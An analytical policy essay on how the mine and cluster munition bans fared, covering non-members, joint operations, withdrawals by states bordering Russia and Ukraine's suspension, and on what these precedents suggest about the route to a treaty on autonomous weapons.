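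A simpler explanation for the American record is that the country did not need mines. Mines mostly help defenders, and after 1991 American forces were usually attacking or fighting insurgents. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that some Gulf War commanders had been reluctant to use mines for fear of slowing or killing their own troops. The United States kept its exception for Korea, the one place where it planned to defend a fixed line against a large army, which is consistent with giving up only what it could spare.

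Cost explains much less. An anti-personnel mine can cost a few dollars and replace several guards, so countries, especially poor ones, have a financial reason to keep it. The cost of alternatives matters more, as with the reliable submunitions that were supposed to replace the American stockpile by 2018.

Pressure on exports clearly affected Textron, but this is consistent with Bower's explanation. Foreign sales became difficult partly because campaigners and treaty members had made cluster munitions controversial, and several European investors refused to hold shares in their manufacturers. The norm affected the company through its customers and shareholders, even though its government rejected the treaty.

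The most serious doubt is that non-members may have held back only because they had little need for the weapons. Few of them fought a long ground war against a comparable army between 2002 and 2022. When India and Pakistan expected such a war in 2001–02, both laid mines along their border, with India laying about two million. Russia also laid mines in Ukraine two decades later. India and Pakistan fought briefly in May 2025, but largely with aircraft, missiles and drones, so that conflict was a poor test of whether they would still lay mines in a ground war.

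The timing of American aid to Ukraine is ambiguous evidence of the norms' influence. The United States waited 17 months after the invasion to send cluster munitions and 33 months to promise anti-personnel mines, although Ukraine was short of ammunition for much of that time. But it also delayed tanks, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles, which no treaty bans. Fear of escalation and doubts about Ukraine's needs could explain part of the wait. Stronger evidence is that officials asked Ukraine for written promises about where it would fire cluster munitions, which they did not do for ordinary shells.

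Campaigners also cite protests by Israel and Cambodia, both outside the cluster munition treaty, as evidence that the norm reaches non-members. Each protested when others allegedly used cluster munitions against it (ICBL-CMC, 2025). This is weak evidence, because governments under attack condemn almost any weapon. Israel also signed a contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States.

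The evidence supports a modest version of Bower's argument. The bans made it embarrassing for non-members to use or sell weapons they could do without, which probably prevented some harm. But the bans did not stop governments from using these weapons when they thought they were fighting for something vital.

### Fighting beside non-members

The bans also affected non-members through their allies. After Norway joined the Mine Ban Treaty, for instance, it had the United States remove American anti-personnel mines from Norwegian depots. Joint operations were legally awkward because both treaties forbid members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. A Canadian officer who helps plan an American air raid, for example, might count as assisting if the American pilots drop cluster bombs.

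The Mine Ban Treaty has no special rule about joint operations with non-members, and several American allies declared that merely taking part in one was not assistance. In Dublin, these allies wanted that protection written into the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and the result was Article 21. Its first two paragraphs require members to encourage other states to join and to make their "best efforts to discourage" them from using cluster munitions. The third paragraph lets members and their soldiers "engage in military cooperation and operations" with non-members that might use the weapon.

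Under the fourth paragraph, a member may not make, stockpile, transfer or use cluster munitions itself during joint operations, or "expressly request" their use when the choice of munition is "within its exclusive control". For example, a British officer who alone decides which munition an American aircraft will drop may not ask for a cluster bomb. The text appears to protect him if he asks only for an air strike and the Americans choose a cluster bomb.

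Members disagree about how much the article permits. Human Rights Watch and many member states read it narrowly, as confirming that soldiers may serve alongside non-members while the ban on assistance still applies. Others read the opening words of paragraph 3, "Notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1", as an exception to that ban. Canada's 2014 law follows the wider reading and lets Canadian officers seconded to a non-member's forces direct or authorise activities that may involve cluster munitions. The wider reading fits the word "notwithstanding" better, but the narrower one is easier to reconcile with the duty to discourage use, since it is odd to discourage an ally from using cluster munitions while helping it use them.

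The war in Ukraine has tested how members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions deal with allies outside it. After the United States announced its first transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Britain had signed the convention and discouraged the weapon's use. His statement probably met Britain's obligation, but the United States sent the shells anyway. German journalists later reported that some had come from an American depot in Germany, which is also a member.

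In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to move nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine through private companies, some of them in Bulgaria, according to Handicap International. Bulgaria has joined the cluster munition treaty, which defines a transfer as physical movement together with a change of ownership and control. A government might therefore argue that letting someone else's weapons cross its territory is not a transfer. Whether it is assistance depends on the same dispute over Article 21.

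Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions lets members fight alongside non-members that use the weapons. Without this concession, Britain, Canada, Australia and other close American allies might have stayed out of the treaty and kept their stockpiles. But by accepting it, members gave up their strongest means of influencing the United States. If the treaty had barred them from fighting beside an army that used cluster munitions, American commanders would have had to choose between using the weapons and keeping these allies in their coalitions.

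### Which pressures would reach autonomous weapons?

Low military need helped the older bans, but it will not help a ban on autonomous weapons. A drone that keeps attacking when the enemy jams its radio link becomes more valuable as jamming spreads, and armies that have such drones give their rivals a reason to want them. Embarrassment would also restrain governments less, because they could deny an autonomous strike with little fear of being contradicted.

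Export pressure might have more effect, particularly on manufacturers that rely on foreign sales because their own countries' armies are small. If members of a future treaty refused to buy drones that can select people as targets, manufacturers would have a reason to offer a version without that function. But a drone company could remove the software from one customer's order and leave it in another's, whereas Textron had to close its production line when it lost its foreign customers. One large customer, such as the company's home government, might also buy enough to make foreign objections unimportant, as the Pentagon did for Israel's revived production.

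Civilian suppliers are open to a different kind of pressure, because they sell mostly to the public and have more to lose from a scandal than arms manufacturers do. In 2018 Google's employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons. As had happened with cluster munitions, managers later saw a reason to reverse the decision, and Google dropped the pledge in February 2025.

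Many other suppliers would not know that they were involved. A company that makes submunitions knows what they are for, but one that makes camera chips may sell the same part for tractors, phones and drones. Investors could exclude Textron because it made one recognisable product. Listing the companies that contribute to autonomous weapons would be much harder, and a list that included every supplier of general-purpose chips or software would cover much of the technology industry.

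Allies may have the most influence, since the United States relies on their bases, airspace and data. A treaty member could refuse to host certain systems, as Norway did with mines, or to share its radar data with them, so American allies would probably ask for another Article 21 before they joined. Copying the old wording would leave a large gap. It forbids a member to expressly request the banned weapon when it has exclusive control over the choice of munition. In a shared network, however, a member's radar might report a vehicle and an ally's software then assign an autonomous drone to attack it, without anyone expressly requesting the drone or any one country having exclusive control over the choice. A rule for such networks would have to specify what members may do with their data, for example by forbidding them to send target data to banned systems.

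Non-members might also accept limits that suit their own armies. The United States rejected the mine ban but kept its own rule that mines must self-destruct, partly because its troops may have to cross the same ground later. In his memorandum, Hegseth tells the services to look at area-denial systems that soldiers can switch on when a threat appears and off when it has passed. Commanders of autonomous weapons could likewise favor time limits and a reliable way to call off an attack, since a drone that searches for too long may attack their own vehicles. An army that wants to stop infantry would not have the same reason to accept a ban on targeting people.

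## What happened when members felt threatened?

Lithuania became the first state to leave either treaty when its withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions took effect in March 2025. Within a year, Lithuania and four other states near Russia had left the Mine Ban Treaty.

| State | Treaty | Notice given | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Convention on Cluster Munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
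| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mine Ban Treaty | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mine Ban Treaty | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mine Ban Treaty | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Only five of the treaty's 166 members left, but they were five of the eight that shared a land border with Russia. Of the other three, Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty and Belarus is Russia's ally. Norway, whose border with Russia is short and far to the north, is the only one of the eight that felt threatened and still accepts the ban in full.

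All five governments cited security as their reason for leaving. In March 2025 ministers from Poland and the Baltic states jointly recommended withdrawal, according to Arms Control Today. They said the military threat to NATO's eastern members had grown, and they wanted their armed forces to have more freedom in choosing weapons. Finland said it still supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but had reassessed its defence needs, according to a statement reposted in Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*.

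Poland has announced the most ambitious plans since then. A deputy defence minister said in December 2025 that the country would make anti-personnel mines for the first time since the Cold War, and the government wants to be able to mine the eastern border within 48 hours. Lithuanian officials spoke in mid-2025 of spending hundreds of millions of euros on mines, many of them anti-tank, and starting production at home. Finnish politicians also wanted domestic production. When Estonia's defence minister recommended leaving the treaty, he said his country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use the banned mines.

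These announcements don't prove that any of the five countries, including Latvia, has new mines in its depots. None of the five is among the governments that Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition found laying anti-personnel mines, which the Associated Press listed as Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions, and it is not among the 18 countries that make them or reserve the right to, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026).

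### Six months' notice, and no exit during a war

Article 20 of each treaty sets out almost identical rules for leaving. A member may withdraw as an exercise of its national sovereignty, but it has to explain its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the UN Secretary-General receives notice of it. If the member is in an armed conflict when the six months run out, it remains bound until the conflict ends.

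Droege and Brehm, the ICRC lawyers, see this last rule as proof that the drafters refused to accept war as a reason to abandon the ban. A treaty about conduct in war would be of little use if members could leave it whenever they were at war. American negotiators asked for easier withdrawal terms at Oslo in 1997 but did not get them.

As a side effect, however, the rule gives the members most exposed to invasion a reason to leave first. A government that fears an invasion has to withdraw in peacetime, even though it may never need the weapon, because it will be too late to leave once an invasion comes. It also loses nothing legally by withdrawing early.

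### Ukraine's suspension

President Zelensky signed a decree on leaving the Mine Ban Treaty on 29 June 2025. But Ukraine was already at war, and under Article 20 its withdrawal would have taken effect only after the fighting ended. On 21 July Ukraine announced instead that it was suspending its obligations until then. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members filed objections with the UN, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025).

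Ukraine argues that a state may suspend some treaty obligations during an international armed conflict, UN News reported. It has also complained that the ban gives an advantage to Russia, which never joined and lays mines on a huge scale.

General treaty law gives this argument some support. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis of the state's consent, and the change must radically transform its remaining obligations under the treaty. Ukraine ratified the mine ban in 2005, when few people expected a full Russian invasion. The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts and clarifies international law, went further in its 2011 articles on treaties in wartime, which allow a state exercising its right of self-defence to suspend a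 treaty incompatible with that right.

But the Commission did not mean this to cover treaties written for war, such as the Geneva Conventions. The mine ban is surely such a treaty, since its members promised "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon. Article 20 weakens Ukraine's case further. Under it, a state at war cannot free itself from the treaty even by giving six months' notice and stating its reasons, so it can hardly do so immediately by calling the step a suspension. The objecting members therefore have the better legal argument, and Landmine Monitor also calls the suspension unlawful.

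The suspension could not excuse Ukraine's earlier conduct in any case, because Ukraine had accepted American mines in late 2024, more than six months before the announcement. UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) reports that Landmine Monitor's policy editor told reporters in December 2025 that Ukraine was using anti-personnel mines and possibly making some, and dismissed its "fantasy suspension". UN News reported signs of new use in 2024 and 2025, some of it apparently by drone, though the scale was unclear.

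Many of the other members that defend the ban also arm Ukraine, which puts them in an uncomfortable position. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide based on interviews with fourteen campaigners, notes that parts of the Global South see hypocrisy in how Europeans apply humanitarian law. It adds that some European states have tolerated arms transfers to Ukraine that they would not have tolerated elsewhere.

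The wartime rule kept Ukraine legally a member, with a duty to report, clear mined land and answer other members' questions, but it did not stop Ukraine from using mines. Without the rule, Ukraine could have lawfully left by early 2026 and owed the other members no explanation. The rule had some value, but it achieved much less than its drafters wanted.

### Are mines worth having on a border with Russia?

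Finland's border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long, and the Baltic states are small enough for an attacker to cross in days. None of them can keep troops everywhere. Mines slow attackers, push them towards ground the defenders have chosen and give reinforcements time to arrive. They are also cheap, and defenders who lay them on their own land can map them and warn their citizens. Governments also argue that Russia would use mines against them whatever treaties they had signed.

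Droege and Brehm counter with a study that the ICRC commissioned in 1996. It reviewed 26 conflicts since the start of the Second World War, and officers from 19 countries endorsed its conclusions. The study found no evidence that anti-personnel mines were indispensable or had high military value. Attackers with the right equipment got through minefields fairly quickly, and the mines worked only where defenders could also fire on people crossing the minefield. The mines also killed soldiers from the army that laid them and limited its movements. Even professional armies rarely marked and mapped their mines as their doctrine required. A panel of military experts reaffirmed the findings in 2004.

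The study is old, and the organisation that paid for it was campaigning for a ban. Its claim about quick breaching is also hard to reconcile with the summer of 2023, when Ukrainian brigades with Western mine-clearing vehicles stalled in Russian minefields. But artillery and drones covered those minefields, which is consistent with the study's findings about fire. Much of what stopped the vehicles was anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty lets members keep.

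For an army that already has anti-vehicle mines, command-detonated charges and drones, anti-personnel mines make it harder for enemy soldiers to lift the anti-vehicle mines by hand. They also hinder attacks on foot, which became common in Ukraine. Drones can watch for infantry too, but bad weather and jamming can stop them, while mines keep working. Anti-personnel mines probably add something to the defence of a thinly held border, but it is less clear that they add enough to justify the danger to the people who live there.

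Until recently, some of the officers responsible for defending the borders with Russia did not think their countries needed to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Droege and Brehm, lawyers at the ICRC, cite statements by the Latvian commander in January 2024 and his Estonian counterpart in December 2024. The Latvian army opposed leaving. The Estonian general said only that his country did not need to leave at that point, which is weaker support than Droege and Brehm suggest. Within months of his remarks, both governments had decided to leave. They may have received new military advice, or wanted to show Russia and their own voters that they would rule nothing out.

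Campaigners reply that new mines would mainly harm the defenders' own people. Mark Hiznay, an editor of Landmine Monitor, warned that clearing new minefields can take decades and that victims will suffer long after a war, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense*. That is true, but a Finnish or Polish government might accept this harm if it expects Russian occupation as the alternative.

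### How the remaining members responded

Human Rights Watch reported that by December 2025 at least 22 members, the UN Secretary-General and more than 100 Nobel laureates had expressed concern about the withdrawals from the mine ban treaty. Many delegations criticised the withdrawals at that month's meeting in Geneva. The treaty's special envoy, Prince Mired of Jordan, warned there that the treaty risked losing its "teeth", according to Arms Control Today. In June 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged states to recommit to ending the use, production and transfer of the banned mines (Global Issues, *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty*, 2026).

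None of this persuaded the states that had left to return, but no wider wave of withdrawals followed. The Associated Press reported that Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so membership fell to 162 rather than 161. Lebanon borders Israel and had been at war as recently as 2024. A threatened state can evidently still see more benefit in a ban than in the weapon, particularly if mines from earlier wars contaminate its land and it does not plan to defend its border with new ones.

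Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions had a chance to answer Lithuania at their Third Review Conference in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. Laos was a pointed choice of host. American bombing left an estimated 80 million unexploded submunitions there, according to Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026).

In July, the Lao presidency circulated a draft declaration, the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026). In it, members "deeply regret" the first withdrawal and worry that it may set a precedent, but they do not name Lithuania and they acknowledge its sovereign right to leave. They promise to work harder with existing members to prevent further exits, but the draft sets no consequences for leaving.

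A Cambodian official quoted in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026) said the conference condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone under any circumstances. The treaty also has a new five-year action plan, which CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) praised for its treatment of the environment. Vanuatu's accession in March 2026 had already restored the membership to 112. But Vanuatu has no army and no hostile neighbour, so it gave up far less by joining than Lithuania would have by staying.

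### Would a narrower ban have kept them?

If the Oslo conference had accepted the American argument in 1997 and allowed mines that destroy themselves, Poland might have had little reason to leave the treaty. Its plan to mine its border within 48 hours suggests that it would lay most mines only when an attack seemed close, and mines that lasted 30 days could cover the first weeks of an invasion. An exception for particular borders, like the one Washington wanted for Korea, would have met the five governments' stated needs even more directly.

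Some evidence for this is that all five left the ban but still belong to the CCW's narrower 1996 protocol.

Lithuania also left the cluster munition treaty, which counts against the idea that a narrower definition would keep threatened members in. That treaty was already narrower than many negotiators had wanted, since it exempts some sensor-fuzed shells. Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions but wanted to be free to use them. An exemption for submunitions with low claimed failure rates might have satisfied it, but would have allowed weapons like the M85 back in. A government that wants to show it will use every available means may not be satisfied with any list of exceptions.

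A narrower mine ban would probably have kept Finland and Poland, but it would also have weakened the rule for some 160 other states over a quarter of a century. Armies far from Russia could have kept short-lived mines, and manufacturers could have gone on selling them. Narrowing the ban would have done more harm than good for mines. It could make more sense for autonomous weapons if most of the states with advanced drones also felt threatened, because a broad ban would then lose the members whose conduct mattered most.

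### Exit terms for a weapon made of software

The mine ban's six-month notice period gave its other members some real warning, because the countries that left had destroyed their mines, except some kept for training, and needed factories or suppliers before they could lay new minefields. A country leaving a ban on autonomous weapons could write and test the software during the notice period, or secretly before it, and install it on the day its exit took effect. A longer notice period would help only if the treaty also banned development and someone could check compliance.

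Drafters also have to decide whether members can suspend the treaty in wartime. They could repeat Article 20 and accept that a desperate member may do what Ukraine did. Or they could allow suspension under strict terms, for example only for a state under armed attack, which would have to report publicly where it used the weapons and stop when the fighting ends. That would keep the state inside the treaty's procedures, but every party to a war tends to say it is defending itself, and a rule that lapses in war gives no protection when it is needed. Because these weapons are meant for war, repeating Article 20 is still the safer choice.

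Having military substitutes for a banned weapon may matter more than either clause. Members of the mine ban could keep anti-vehicle mines and operator-fired charges, which is partly why commanders could once say they did not need anti-personnel mines. The closest substitute for an autonomous drone is one whose operator picks the target and which keeps following it even if jamming then cuts the radio link. A ban that kept paragraph 25's exclusion for such drones would leave a threatened army with much of the protection against jamming that it wants from autonomy.

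The ICRC's proposed ban on systems that target people is narrower still, and an army could obey it while using autonomous drones against tanks. The countries that left the mine ban could also stop vehicles lawfully, but they wanted something more against soldiers on foot, and the ICRC's proposal would leave the same gap. Governments that favour the proposal should ask the Finnish and Polish general staffs now how they would stop an infantry assault under heavy jamming without autonomous drones that target people, and pay for the alternatives they identify before the treaty opens for signature.

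## Is it better to negotiate with the military powers or without them?

The governments that would give up most under a ban on autonomous weapons are also well placed to prevent one. In the CCW, the United States or Russia can block any definition that covers a weapon it wants to keep. Governments that negotiate elsewhere can agree on a stricter definition, but the powers that stay away can ignore it.

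The CCW veto gives a government more power than it first appears to. A new protocol binds only the members that choose to accept it, and it takes effect six months after the twentieth member accepts. A government can therefore insist on a weaker rule for everybody and then decline to accept it.

In return, the military powers may accept the result. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty but belong to the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines. The protocol gives their critics a legal standard to cite, but the standard is low and did not keep Russia from mining Ukraine.

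### How the Ottawa and Oslo processes worked

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Because the date was fixed, a government that wasn't ready risked missing the signing, rather than holding up everyone else as it can in the CCW.

A small core group of states ran the process between meetings. Austria wrote the drafts, while Germany, Belgium and Norway hosted talks. Regional conferences gave governments with mined land, many of them African, time to study the subject and coordinate. Only governments that had endorsed the goal of a ban could vote at the final negotiations; the rest attended as observers, as did the campaigners. Governments that wanted exceptions could still take part, as the United States did, but they had to argue about the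 terms of a ban rather than whether to have one, and they could not block a two-thirds majority.

Norway copied most of this ten years later. Only 25 states had backed a declaration on cluster munitions that Sweden presented at the CCW's 2006 review conference, and supporters feared that too few would come to Oslo. Norway set the end of 2008 as its deadline and formed a core group with Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See. Governments had to endorse a declaration issued in Wellington in February 2008 before they could take full part in the Dublin negotiations.

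Neither treaty's final text went to a vote. The two-thirds rule mattered because delegations that expected to lose stopped pressing their demands.

States still had to bargain after leaving the CCW, because a treaty among willing states can be only as strict as its most valued members will accept. Britain, France and Germany joined the Oslo Process, and other delegations accepted the exemption for sensor-fuzed shells and the article on fighting beside non-members partly to keep countries like these in.

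### Rosert and Sauer's comparison with lasers and landmines

In 2020 Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer asked whether the campaign against autonomous weapons should follow the same model. They sorted a campaign's choices into three kinds: how it describes the problem, how it wins allies and pressures governments, and where it wants governments to negotiate. They compared autonomous weapons with anti-personnel mines, which governments banned outside the CCW, and with blinding lasers, which governments banned inside it.

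The ban on blinding lasers is the best precedent for keeping negotiations in the CCW. Around thirty countries had taken an interest in military lasers, and a beam that destroys a tank's optical sights can also destroy the eyes of the soldier looking through them. Sweden and Switzerland began to pursue a ban in 1986. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and relied on medical evidence and quiet persuasion. The United States initially opposed a ban but led the effort after adopting its own policy against using such weapons. CCW members adopted the protocol in October 1995, before blinding lasers had become a regular part of any army's arsenal.

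American support also shaped the definition. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever device an army used. Britain and the United States wanted to cover only weapons designed to blind permanently, so that armies could keep lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even though these might blind somebody by accident. The Americans prevailed in a closed meeting.

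The result was narrow but well drafted. It covers lasers designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". This wording avoids the loophole that the same forum created seven months later by putting "primarily" into its definition of anti-personnel mines. Consensus can evidently produce a fairly tight definition, as it did for a weapon the powers could do without, but it produced a looser one for mines, which they already owned in large numbers.

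Rosert and Sauer found that the campaign against autonomous weapons had built alliances much as its predecessors did, with 160 organisations in 66 countries by May 2020. But they thought its message and its plans for a negotiating forum suited the subject poorly. Mine campaigners could show photographs of people who had lost legs, and everyone can imagine being blinded by a laser. Autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury and may look exactly like remotely piloted ones. The phrase "killer robots" attracted attention but made the problem sound like science fiction. Campaigners also argued that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers, and Rosert and Sauer warned that better technology might invalidate that argument.

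They objected above all to treating autonomous weapons as a category. In their view, autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and one system may have more of it for one task than for another. A ban on a category needs a clear definition of what belongs to it, and they doubted that anyone could write one. They recommended a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, justified by human dignity. They also advised campaigners to stay in the CCW and challenge its practice of deciding by consensus, which the convention does not strictly require.

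The objection about categories is persuasive about hardware, but a treaty can prohibit a function without identifying a distinct object. The laser protocol, for example, bans only lasers designed to blind. A duty of human control also shifts the dispute to the meaning of "control". Türkiye has already denied that control has to be constant or direct, and other armies with fast defensive weapons have the same reason to interpret the duty loosely.

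Their advice to reform the CCW has held up less well. Members would have to change their voting practice over the objections of the states that benefit from it. At the November 2026 review conference, Russia blocked even the existing rules of procedure.

### The case for leaving the CCW

The campaign had moved towards Rosert and Sauer's position by the time they published. Its 2019 treaty proposals already included a positive duty to maintain human control. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) asked for both that duty and a ban on systems that target people. This combination is a reasonable reply to the objection about categories, because the duty can apply broadly while the ban covers a smaller group of weapons that drafters can define by their target profiles.

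The campaign told governments that starting negotiations mattered more than which forum they used. If some states refused to take part, it said, those that "still value international law" should go ahead without them.

Human Rights Watch made a more detailed case for an alternative process in 2022. It argued that the consensus rule let a handful of states hold back the rest, and pointed to the bans on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, which governments negotiated in other forums. Those processes had a common purpose, set firm deadlines, made decisions by vote and were open to states that shared the aim. Human Rights Watch thought supporters could do the same on their own or through the UN General Assembly, and that a strong treaty would put pressure on states that didn't join.

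This argument's claim about procedure is hard to dispute, because governments finished both older treaties quickly. The claim about pressure is weaker, since Bower's evidence comes mostly from years when states outside the landmine treaty had little need for mines.

Rosert and Sauer had a more practical reason to think it was too early to leave. They thought a new norm needs support from about a third of the world's states, including some influential ones. In 2020 only 30 states backed a ban, and no government had taken the lead, as Canada had on mines and Norway on cluster munitions. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument. Many of those countries want to regulate most autonomous weapons instead of banning them all, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but support has clearly grown.

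A possible core group has also appeared. In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly proposed negotiating a CCW protocol, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Four of the seven, Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, were in the core group that ran the Oslo Process. Their diplomats know how to organise a treaty outside the CCW, although this proposal is for one inside it.

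### What governments wanted in November 2026

The seven states proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the committee responsible for the mandate, sought a proposal that more governments could accept. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that his draft of 23 October allowed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. Norway asked for a strong mandate covering "prohibitions and regulations", and Egypt wanted a fixed end date. Belgium warned that failure would damage confidence in the CCW.

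The United States preferred voluntary norms. According to Jurist, Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it had asked the Expert Group to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

Russia also used procedure effectively. It blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak, so delegates spent the whole week in informal meetings and never adopted an agenda. Under the resulting mandate, the Expert Group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Russia had refused the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said Russia had also insisted on dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" from the text (quoted in Deen (2026), *UN’s Attempt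 to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The agreed wording allows a delegation to spend two years drafting without conceding that the text should forbid anything.

States kept Schialer's deadline of 2028 but not his protocol. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a diplomat who said that the military powers had imposed many obstacles but that a protocol "remains a possibility". Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had said that states should reject any mandate without a specified outcome as a waste of resources. They accepted one anyway, which suggests that most supporters of a treaty were not yet ready to leave the CCW.

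How much a treaty can achieve without the military powers may depend on whether Britain, France and Germany join it. All three have looked for a middle course. France and Germany proposed a political declaration in 2017 and later supported the two-tier approach. Britain joined the United States and others in 2023 in proposing draft articles based on existing humanitarian law. All three are large arms producers, and their forces plan to fight alongside American ones. If they joined such a treaty, many manufacturers would have to follow its definition, but the three would surely bargain over that definition, as they did over cluster munitions in Dublin.

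Rauf raised another difficulty for a coalition that needs both Europe and the Global South. Speaking personally, he said many delegations see the EU as hypocritical because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine but says relatively little about Gaza and the attacks on Iran. The two sides can still work together, as they do in the group of seven, which includes three Latin American states and three EU members.

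### How much support do the votes show?

Campaigners often cite votes in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and gives every UN member one vote. The committee has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Attention to an "urgent need" |
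| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completed elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | An advance to negotiations in the CCW |

The figures for the first three years come from Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and those for 2026 come from Løvold. Support held steady as the resolutions became more demanding, which is more encouraging than any single total.

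Still, the 163 governments that voted for the 2026 resolution may not all want a binding treaty, let alone one without the military powers. The resolution called for "an instrument", which could be voluntary, and asked the CCW to negotiate it. A government can vote for that without risking new obligations when it knows that others will block the talks in Geneva.

Other counts are lower. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* was published at the midpoint of the review conference, but Jurist describes those states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. By early September, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Expert Group's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That is probably the most useful number for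 planning a treaty, because these governments had committed to a next step.

Which states withheld support matters as much as the vote totals. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against the 2026 resolution. When the full General Assembly voted in 2024, the abstainers included China, India, Israel, Türkiye, Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The last four have since left the Mine Ban Treaty. A treaty without them would leave out many of the European armies with the strongest reason to buy autonomous drones.

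### Three routes to a treaty

| | CCW protocol | General Assembly treaty | Treaty among willing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the definition | Every CCW member has a veto | A majority, if the negotiators allow votes | A two-thirds majority, on past practice |
| Likely definition | Paragraph 25 or something narrower | At least as broad as paragraph 25 | Potentially the strictest, unless larger armies bargain for exemptions |
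| Likely members | Could include the powers, if they choose to join | Many states, probably few of the powers | Committed states first, others later |
| Speed | A text in 2028 at the earliest, and perhaps none | Under a year for the nuclear weapons ban | 12 to 18 months for the mine and cluster munition treaties |

A less familiar CCW procedure might weaken the veto. Under Article 8, any member can propose a new protocol, and the UN Secretary-General then asks the others whether to hold a conference on it. If a majority agrees, currently at least 65 members, the conference goes ahead and every state may attend. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted 66 CCW members, one more than the minimum, among the governments ready to negotiate from the Expert Group's text.

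That margin is thin, and some of the 66 might hesitate to overrule the United States. The negotiators would then have to agree on how to make decisions. Article 8 requires them to adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which governments adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could attend and claim that they still had a veto. Under this procedure, governments would at least have to state in writing whether they wanted negotiations.

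In 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to open negotiations on a ban on nuclear weapons, and in July 2017 the negotiating conference adopted a treaty by 122 votes to one. The negotiators got the strict text they wanted, but no nuclear-armed state took part in the talks or has joined the treaty since.

Governments negotiated the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, by consensus, and the United States, Russia and China took part. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to three. This method keeps the military powers involved in the drafting without letting any single state block adoption. However, the text retains whatever concessions those powers won, and they may still refuse to join. China joined in 2020, but Russia never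 signed, and the United States signed but later said it would not ratify.

For autonomous weapons, the Arms Trade Treaty is the more useful precedent. The Expert Group already has a definition that the military powers did not block, and it can use 2027 and 2028 to draft rules based on it. If the United States or Russia then rejected the result, supporters could take it to the General Assembly and add prohibitions that the CCW had refused. They would need to protect paragraph 25 in the meantime, because concessions made in the CCW to seek consensus would be hard to reverse in the General Assembly if consensus failed.

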